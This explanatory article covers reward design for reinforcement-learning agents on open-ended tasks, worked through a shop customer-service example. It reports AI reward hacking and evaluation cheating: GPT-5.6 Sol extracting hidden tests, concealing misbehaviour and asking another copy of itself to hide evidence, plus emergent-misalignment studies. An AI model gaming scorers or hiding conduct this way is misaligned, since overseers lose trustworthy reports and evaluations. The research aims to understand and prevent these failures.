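# Choosing reward signals for training AI agents on open-ended tasks

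## What a reward does, and which tasks lack a clear one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. The method became well known through games such as Go. Over the past few years, developers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and increasingly to agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a database or email.

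A reward, or reward signal, is a number that training pushes an agent to increase. For some tasks a trainer can supply one easily, because a sum has a right answer and software either passes its tests or fails them. People can often recognise good work in jobs such as advising customers or running a shop, but they have no agreed way to measure it, so the trainer has to choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want. Training then raises the proxy, but whether it also improves the work depends on how well the trainer chose.

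### From a score to a changed model

Suppose an online shop that sells walking boots and outdoor clothing uses an agent for customer service. The agent reads messages, looks up products and past orders, answers questions, recommends things to buy and can issue refunds. Companies already sell agents like this. Intercom, a customer-service software firm, offers Fin for service, sales and ecommerce together, and VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on whether real conversations resolved the customer's query. Intercom's own performance figures are weak evidence of quality, but they establish that the shop agent is a realistic case.

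Suppose a customer writes that her last boots leaked and that she needs new ones for a wet week in Scotland. Everything the agent does from that message to its last action is one episode. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. The policy is partly random, so the same message can produce different replies, and training relies on those differences.

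The aim of training fits on one line:

J(π) = E[R(τ)]

Here π is the policy, τ is an episode, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy would produce on the tasks it is given. So J(π) is the policy's average reward, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to increase J. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Apart from that penalty, R is the only part of the formula that can reflect what the owner wants for the shop.

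Trainers cannot compute the average over every possible episode, so they estimate it from samples. One common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies GRPO to whole agent episodes, with one reward for each.

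Four attempts at the leaking-boots message might go like this. The scores can come from anywhere for the moment.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the complaint, pushes the dearest boots | 0.2 | −0.25 | 25% | 19% |
| Apologises, links to the boots page | 0.4 | −0.05 | 25% | 23% |
| Refunds the old pair, suggests nothing | 0.4 | −0.05 | 25% | 23% |
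| Refunds the old pair, suggests a waterproof pair in her size | 0.8 | +0.35 | 25% | 35% |

The scores add up to 1.8, so their mean is 0.45. Subtracting the mean from each score gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than its group. A positive advantage raises the probability of that attempt and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

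The last two columns show the effect in a toy policy that can give only these four replies and starts with an equal chance of giving each. One update multiplies each reply's chance by e raised to the power of its advantage, then rescales the results to total 100%. This raises the average reward, J, which training aims to increase, from 0.45 to 0.50. A real model doesn't keep a list of replies. The update changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, so it also affects replies to other customers and about other products, for better or worse.

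The full GRPO algorithm divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 0.22 here, which turns them into −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. It also caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing an attempt's probability.

The update made the third reply less likely, even though it was decent, because the group contained a better one. If all four replies had scored 0.4, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how learning stagnates for this reason when attempts are too similar. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, told an audience of engineers in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that tasks the agent always passes or always fails give it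 little to learn from.

The score also comes without a reason. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard GRPO applies a single advantage to every word of a response. If the fourth reply had also invented a two-year guarantee, the update would have reinforced the invention along with the good advice. Likewise, if the scorer happens to favour long replies, training will teach the agent to write long replies. Practitioners call it reward hacking when the score rises in ways that do not serve the trainer's purpose.

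### Tasks that a program can score

Early successes came from settings where people had designed both the environment and the scoring. Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind describes several of them in a workshop paper (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). The reward for Go was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Even that required a human decision, since computer Go uses a special rule set so that the end of every game can be scored. For a racing game, developers at Sony found that rewarding progress round the track was insufficient, because the agent would stay behind a fast opponent and collect points safely, so they added a reward for overtaking.

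Mathematics and code both suit verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the result. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not (Yin, Fu and colleagues, *Where and What to Reward*, 2026). For code, a suite of tests takes the place of the reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games. *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

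The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI. A base model made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded for correct answers and for following a few formatting rules. The training used no human examples of how to reason. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts each, or roughly 5.3 million scored answers, a volume that only an automatic scorer could handle.

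Jason Wei, an AI researcher, has tried to generalise from results like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that a task is easy to train on to the extent that it meets five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a checker can verify a solution in seconds, it can verify many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The support for this rule of thumb is informal. Wei observes that models have solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that nearly all the popular ones meet every condition except the last, since most benchmarks only mark a solution right or wrong. The rule still gives a useful list of what the shop lacks.

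Program checks also have gaps, even for code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes to real software bugs with automatic tests. After allowing for noise in the reviewers' decisions, METR (2026) estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback, so the figure may not hold for newer agents. The gap arose because the tests covered only part of what the maintainers cared about, which is a more lasting problem.

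### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has no answer key or test that settles whether the agent did it well. Several difficulties tend to occur together in such tasks, and the shop has all of them.

A good reply to the customer with the leaking boots should be accurate about the product, fair about the refund, polite, brief, and of some use to the business. Two good replies may share almost no sentences, and a middling one may handle the refund correctly but make mistakes about the boots. Jin and colleagues describe open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, with many valid answers that succeed only in part. Brown gives the examples of refunds and purchases, where a program can confirm that the transaction went through, but that doesn't show whether it was the right choice for that customer.

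Judges also disagree. METR's reviewers, who did not know who had written each change, also judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. On average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. But these were experts judging short pieces of code with a stated purpose, and a shop owner, a support manager and a customer have more to disagree about. Mathewson adds that people "sometimes disagree with themselves from one day to the next", which limits how precise any score built from their opinions can be.

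Some tasks also lack a clear reward because their results take a long time to arrive. The customer learns whether the boots keep water out when she gets to Scotland, and the shop learns whether she will buy from it again perhaps a year later. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Delay hurts training because the model needs a great many scores, and because many other events in the meantime could have caused a late result.

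Finally, an agent's actions can change how people behave, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same however many times a model attempts it. Customers who discover that a complaint brings a quick refund may complain more, and a customer who gets a rude answer may never write again. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that a trainable task has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable, so that the system can start afresh and practise many times. A live shop meets none of these conditions well. Its owner can restore a database to yesterday's state, but cannot undo the agent's effect on customers.

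Training on tasks with clear answers can improve a model's performance on open-ended ones, but in an experiment by Yin and colleagues it helped much less than training on chat prompts. They trained copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Mathematics problems with an answer checker raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its win rate on a benchmark of open-ended requests from 4.3% to 29.9%. Chat prompts scored by a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer, raised the mathematics score to 79.2% and the win rate to 61.2%. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached a win rate of only 30.3%.

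So some skill carries over, but then the gains level off. This result comes from small models answering single requests. Another language model judged the open-ended comparisons, so part of the difference may reflect preferences that the two scoring models share. But DeepSeek-AI saw a similar pattern in a much larger model, where training on reasoning tasks did little for scores that depend on user preference. It added reward models to train for user preference and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training against them for longer risked reward hacking. It also reports that a dependable reward for writing is hard to build.

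### The signals on offer

A trainer who cannot check the answer can still measure many things related to it. For the shop agent, the possible reward signals fall into four groups.

| Signal | In the shop | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | The quoted price matches the database; the refund is within policy | Facts on record, instantly and cheaply | Whether the reply helped |
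| Rubrics with a judge model | A second language model marks the reply against a weighted list of criteria | Relevance, tone and completeness in the text | Events after the reply; the judge's own mistakes |
| User reactions | A thumbs-up, a follow-up complaint, a recommendation the customer acts on | How the customer responded at the time | Silent customers; errors that customers cannot detect |
| Outcome metrics | Sales, profit, returns, repeat purchases | What happened in the business afterwards | Why it happened; harm that never reaches the accounts |

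The families can be combined. Jin and colleagues train a model to write small web applications. They give 0 to output with an invalid format or faulty source code, and 0.1 to code that would fail when run. Working applications get between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many of the listed requirements they meet and how serious the failures are. The shop could similarly give no credit to a reply that quotes a false price, even if the rest is charming.

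The four families also differ in whether they can score a reply that was never sent. The update above needs scores for four replies to one customer, but the shop can send her only one. A program or a judge model can score all four drafts. Her reaction, and whatever she later buys or returns, exist only for the draft that was sent. One way to learn from these outcomes is to simulate the customer, but then the reward is only as good as the simulation. Another is to replace the group average with a prediction of how well such conversations usually go, as an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, does. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the predictor is typically a second model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train accurately when the only score arrives at the end.

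## Why agents game the reward they are given

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

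The algorithm had worked correctly, because it raised the average reward and the reward counted targets. The online shop could make the same mistake by rewarding its agent for closing conversations quickly. Refunding everyone who complains is a very quick way to do that, so an agent that tried it a few times by chance would learn to do it more.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out a formal definition of the problem. It concerns a pair of rewards: the true one, which captures everything the trainer wants, and the proxy that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

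J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward, as before. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and makes the work worse. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a rise in the proxy can never come with a fall in the true reward.

Their example is a household robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms that scores higher is worse overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worse overall. Roughly, a reward can safely leave things out as long as their combined value doesn't exceed the value of any single thing it counts.

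The robot has only eight plans to choose from. A language model is partly random, so it has infinitely many policies, which makes reward hacking much harder to rule out. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all such random (stochastic) policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases. Either one reward gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training, or both rewards rank every policy in the same order, which means the trainer has already solved the problem.

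A small example from the shop makes the reason visible. The proxy here is the customer's rating, and the numbers are invented.

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fob the customer off | 0 | 0 |
| Refund at once, give no advice | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Refund and recommend the right boots | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a weighted coin: 60% the best policy, 40% the worst | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The true value and the proxy score rank the first three policies in the same order, so a trainer who compared only those would think the proxy safe. But the coin-toss policy has a higher true value than the quick refund (0.6 against 0.4) and a lower proxy score (0.6 against 0.8). Training that moved the agent from the coin toss to the quick refund would raise the ratings but hurt the shop.

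The same trick works against nearly any proxy. A policy's average reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there. Choosing between two policies with a weighted coin toss therefore gives the weighted average of their values, on both the true reward and the proxy. So any policy in between can be matched by some coin toss between the best and the worst. On the true reward, the quick refund matches a coin that picks the best policy 40% of the time, and on the proxy it matches one that picks the best policy 80% of the time. Whenever those two percentages differ, a coin set between them is better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other. The trick fails only if the percentages agree for every possible policy, in which case the proxy is the true reward on a different scale.

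This version of the argument assumes an agent that tosses its coin once and sticks to the result for the whole conversation. Skalse and colleagues extend it to agents that choose each action afresh, and to any set of policies with room to vary a little in every direction. Their result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. It also applies to language models, because they give every possible next word some probability.

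Useful safe proxies can exist for a finite list of policies, such as the first three rows of the table. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* claimed that they exist for any list containing two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each one reaches each situation and takes each action) not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no useful proxy can be both safe and different from the original.

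Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. Among infinitely many policies, one pair ranked in the wrong order is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. They note that a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They also write that, as of 2022, careful developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

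Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the shop, the natural reference policy is the model before training, so the owner would ask whether maximising ratings leaves customers worse served than they were at the start. That is closer to what an owner wants to know, but it requires some way of measuring the true reward.

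### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

The theorem shows that a proxy can fail, but not how. The general pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four mechanisms, all of which could occur in the shop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these mechanisms.

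Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a judge model marks the agent's replies, and each mark equals the reply's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. Selecting the highest marks selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where both are normally distributed:

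expected quality above average = mark above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, a reply marked 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. If the error has three times the variance, the reply is only half a point better. The owner gets less improvement than the marks suggest but is not harmed, because quality still rises with the mark.

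*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless, and in the strong form it does harm. Long tails make the law more likely to hold. A judge model that is usually off by a little but occasionally gives a terrible reply full marks would therefore be dangerous, because the harder training searches for high marks, the more of the replies it finds will be ones the judge got badly wrong.

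Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the agent outside the range where the measure worked. Among the shop staff's replies, longer ones may well be better because they cover sizing and care instructions. A reward model that learned this from them would keep rewarding length after the agent's replies had reached two thousand words. Gao and colleagues report that optimised models produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* treats this mechanism as more alarming than noise, which ordinary statistics can correct for, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

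In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Suppose the shop's records show that customers who received a size chart returned fewer boots. The reason may be that careful shoppers ask for size charts and would have chosen well anyway. If so, an agent rewarded for sending charts will send one to everybody without reducing returns.

Adversarial failure requires someone to game the measure deliberately. A customer might work out that the word "leaked" brings an automatic refund. An agent might write in a customer's record that she was satisfied, if the program that computes the reward reads that record. It might also tailor its writing to a judge model's rubric or coax customers into a thumbs-up. Better statistics help little, since whoever is gaming the reward adapts to whatever the trainer measures.

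### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

No reward can include everything a shop owner cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens to the omitted things when they compete with the included ones for the same resources.

Suppose the shop agent has ten units of computing to divide, for each customer, between selling and care, which covers checking facts and sorting out problems. The value of each to the owner is the natural logarithm of the units spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The reward counts only selling.

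| Units on selling | Units on care | Value of selling (rewarded) | Value of care (not rewarded) | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −2.30 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −4.61 | −2.30 |

Shifting toward selling helps the owner at first, because the agent had been putting too little into it. Beyond an even split, the owner loses more from reduced care than they gain from extra selling, yet the reward keeps rising. The value of selling can never exceed 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, while the value of care falls without limit as its share approaches zero.

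The general theorem has several conditions. The owner's satisfaction must rise with every attribute of the world that she cares about. The attributes must share a constraint that eventually makes it impossible to have more of all of them. The reward must rise with each attribute it covers, and must cover fewer of them than she cares about. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for her. Formally, the possible states that give her at least any given level of satisfaction must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This condition typically holds because of diminishing returns.

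If these conditions hold and at least one attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough, optimising the reward for long enough pushes her satisfaction below any given level. This is true for any choice of rewarded attributes and any training algorithm.

In the proof, whenever an attribute omitted from the reward is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something that is rewarded. Every state the owner would accept allows such a swap, so none of them has the highest possible reward.

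Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, a reward built from any two of the four attributes improves the overall result for a while, but the gains then level off and turn into a loss.

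The theorem describes optimisation that never stops, whereas real training runs end. The condition about how far an attribute can fall also points to a defence. If a program blocked every reply that had not gone through a fact check, that would limit how far care could fall and how much the owner could lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two other remedies. The first is to make the agent keep the attributes omitted from the reward exactly as they were. This guarantees that gains on the reward are real gains, but it is hard to do for a long list that nobody has written down. The second is to have a person keep revising the reward to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the agent can waste resources freely, the best available guarantee comes from switching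 it off immediately.

### How far training can push a proxy

In the toy shop, pursuing the reward helped up to an even split and did harm beyond it. Gao and colleagues tried to find where that turning point falls in real language models. Their 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are out of date, but later work still builds on the curve they found.

Gao and colleagues needed too many judgements to afford human judges, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label which answer scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised a policy against each small model while tracking the gold score, which let them see the small model's score diverge from the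 gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

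R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α sets how fast the score improves at first and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve runs like this:

| Distance d | Gold reward R(d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. There ln d = α/β − 1, which is 1 here, so d is 2.72. The gain falls to zero at ln d = α/β = 2, where d is 7.39. Beyond that point the trained model is worse than the one the trainer started with, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. The proxy score keeps climbing, so the trainer gets no warning from it.

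Gao and colleagues link the two constants to mechanisms of Goodhart's law. They attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores in the early, roughly straight part of the curve to noise in the proxy. They attribute most of the later fall, governed by β, to extremal failure, in which the policy's answers drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more labelled comparisons also reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

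Some results are counterintuitive. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no faster than one with 1.2 billion, although it had less to gain. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, the usual precaution, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. In effect, the penalty only stopped the run earlier, though this finding may depend on the training settings.

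Their formula also suggests that collecting fresh human judgements during training and retraining the reward model on them would help. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. In the example above, four rounds would lift the score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this result from untested assumptions, and it must fail for very many short rounds, because the formula probably breaks down near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

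Later research has confirmed the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found the same rise and fall. The 2022 formula fit with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may have no special significance. Correcting for answer length, a suspected cause, did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

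The 2022 results left the effect of the amount of preference data unresolved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses it with a proof and an experiment. In the paper's theory, the best achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A trainer should therefore let the policy move further only in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because moving less wastes some of the data and moving more risks overoptimisation.

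To check this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on them. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted curve, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and growth in direct proportion to the data explained 57.1%. Under either logarithmic curve, the peak gain grows slowly with more data. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%.

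The experiment selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one by reinforcement learning, and its judge was a machine. Gao and colleagues also used a machine judge, and they point out that their set-up cannot measure the further gap between what a judge marks as better and what people want. For the shop, that gap may well be larger than the one the experiment measured.

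### Agents that go after the scorer

Gao and colleagues left adversarial failure out of their account because they thought the models of 2022 were not capable of it. They cautioned that the curve might stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy. By 2026 such manipulation had become realistic, at least for software tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from an evaluation, where a score measures a finished model instead of training it. In June, METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were meant to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.

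METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run in the same basic set-up. In one case the model submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

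| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so the highest number mostly reflects the cheating. An owner who saw only a score computed in the last way would badly overestimate what the agent could do. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also notes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the model's training may not be the whole cause.

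The model also concealed misbehaviour, and in incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found some reassurance in how visible the misconduct was, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. It added that a much better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

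An agent that learns to cheat on its tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it without using any reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy examples of insecure code, and the models went on to claim that humans should be enslaved, to give malicious advice and to deceive. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem under conditions closer to ordinary practice. They used real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, together with training on synthetic documents, and reported strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

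The follow-up study dropped the documents and used reinforcement learning alone. Its model learned to hack rewards in particular contexts and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. It generalised little beyond pursuing success or reward where that was easy. The documents may explain the difference, although the two studies also trained in different environments. It is therefore unclear whether a shop agent that learned to game its refund score would also start lying to the owner, for example about stock. The narrower danger, that it would look for similar shortcuts in its other tasks, appeared in both studies.

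An agent that games its reward may not want the reward itself. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the usual kind of reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. During training, the reward determines which behaviours the update strengthens, but this doesn't require the agent to represent the reward or value it.

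In the leaking-boots example, too, the scores arrived only after the agent had written its replies. An agent trained on a bad score might refund everybody because refunding had become a habit. To test whether it was a reward optimizer, one would have to give it a way to set its own score to the maximum while ignoring the customer, and see whether it used it.

Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, a family that includes proximal policy optimization. It does not cover an agent that plans by searching for whatever its reward model will score highest. The 2026 evidence does not settle whether a model that digs out a hidden answer is pursuing the score or has learned that digging is how such tasks get done. However, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment that was testing it, which makes the first explanation harder to dismiss than it was in 2022.

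The disagreement has practical consequences for a trainer. If Turner is right, once the trainer corrects a reward that favors needless refunds, training no longer strengthens the habit and can gradually remove it. A true reward optimizer would still take any opportunity to alter its own score, even if the reward accurately described good service, so the shop would have to prevent it from accessing the scoring system.

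## Deciding what the reward should measure

Keeping an agent away from its scoring system doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, as the points did in OpenAI's boat race. A trainer can catch some of these mismatches before training starts by discussing a written description of the reward with the owner and the support staff.

### Writing down what the shop wants

The owner should first state in plain words what the agent is for, whom it serves and over what period. "Good customer service" specifies none of these. "Customers get kit that suits them at a price they think fair, and come back next year, without the shop refunding money it doesn't owe" is clumsier but more specific. Under this goal, a sale returned two weeks later counts as a failure, which it would not under a goal about single conversations.

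It is easy to misjudge whom the agent should serve. Mathewson points out that researchers and game designers wrote most of the early rewards, and that ethical questions arise when the people who write a reward are not the ones affected by the resulting behaviour. In the shop, the owner writes the reward, but the agent's behaviour affects customers and support staff. An agent that passes every angry customer to support staff may score very well under a goal that mentions only customers.

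People who struggle to state their standards can often apply them to a specific case. Mathewson suggests asking them to describe the end state they would like, to judge what an agent achieved in a transcript, or to rank several transcripts. For example, three members of the support staff could each rank the same twenty old conversations. If two of them disagree, asking them why may reveal a quality that nobody had listed.

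The owner uses the answers to make one list of qualities the shop wants more of and another of things that must never happen. Qualities trade off against each other, so a longer reply can be worth it if it is more accurate. But no amount of politeness makes up for sending one customer's address to another. Both lists need to be long because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, training can worsen whatever the reward omits.

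The owner then sorts every item into what a program can check now, what a judge (human or machine) can assess now, and what can be known only later. One item often has parts in all three groups. With a refund, for example, a program can confirm that it is within policy and a judge can assess whether it was reasonable in this case, but the owner will learn only later whether the customer comes back with the same complaint.

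### Paying for results or for steps

The owner often cares most about the items that show up late, but rewarding only those ignores how the agent got there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. If the shop rewards the agent whenever a customer keeps the boots, an agent that found the right size gets the same reward as one that falsely told her she couldn't return them.

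A process-based reward scores how the agent did each step, without waiting for the result. It can tell those two agents apart, and it gives the learner much more feedback. OpenAI trained its agent for the video game Dota 2 on a weighted mix of game signals that experts in the game had chosen. It also tried a version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. According to Mathewson, this version trained about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training.

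An outcome reward has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance what good steps look like. A process-based reward requires a person or model with that knowledge, and the agent can learn only what that person or model recognises as good.

### When a high score implies good work

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls the general version of this difficulty the reward engineering problem. An agent A attempts a task and leaves a transcript. An overseer H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions, reads the transcript and gives it a reward between 0 and 1, using whatever tools help. How should H score the transcript so that A's best way to earn a high reward is to make good decisions?

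H has to be both smarter than A and better informed about what is good in the case at hand. Then A's best strategy is to work out what is really good, because that is also its best guess at what H will reward. But A has an advantage because it knows how it produced its answer. If A is asked to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes, H might have to look at every picture in the world to catch it. In the shop, the agent can write in one sentence that reviewers with wide feet love a certain boot, but checking the claim means reading all the reviews.

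H can narrow the gap by looking at how A worked. The shop's logs show whether A opened the reviews, but nothing about claims it drew from memory. H could also train A to explain its answers, but this conflicts with training it to score well when an honest explanation would lower the score.

A could instead imitate H, but it may lack the skill. If H stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time, a clumsier A that copies the quick method may fail every time, though it could have succeeded by going slowly. A trainer could also infer a reward from H's behaviour. But a flawless tower doesn't show whether H would give up height or stability if it had to choose, just as the best salesperson's transcripts don't show what she would cut if she were short of time. An inferred reward used for training also has the same blind spots as any other scorer.

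For the shop, this means the judge must see what the agent saw, including the stock database, order history and reviews. Even then, the judge may not be more capable than the agent, since it will most likely be another language model.

### Scoring each step by foresight

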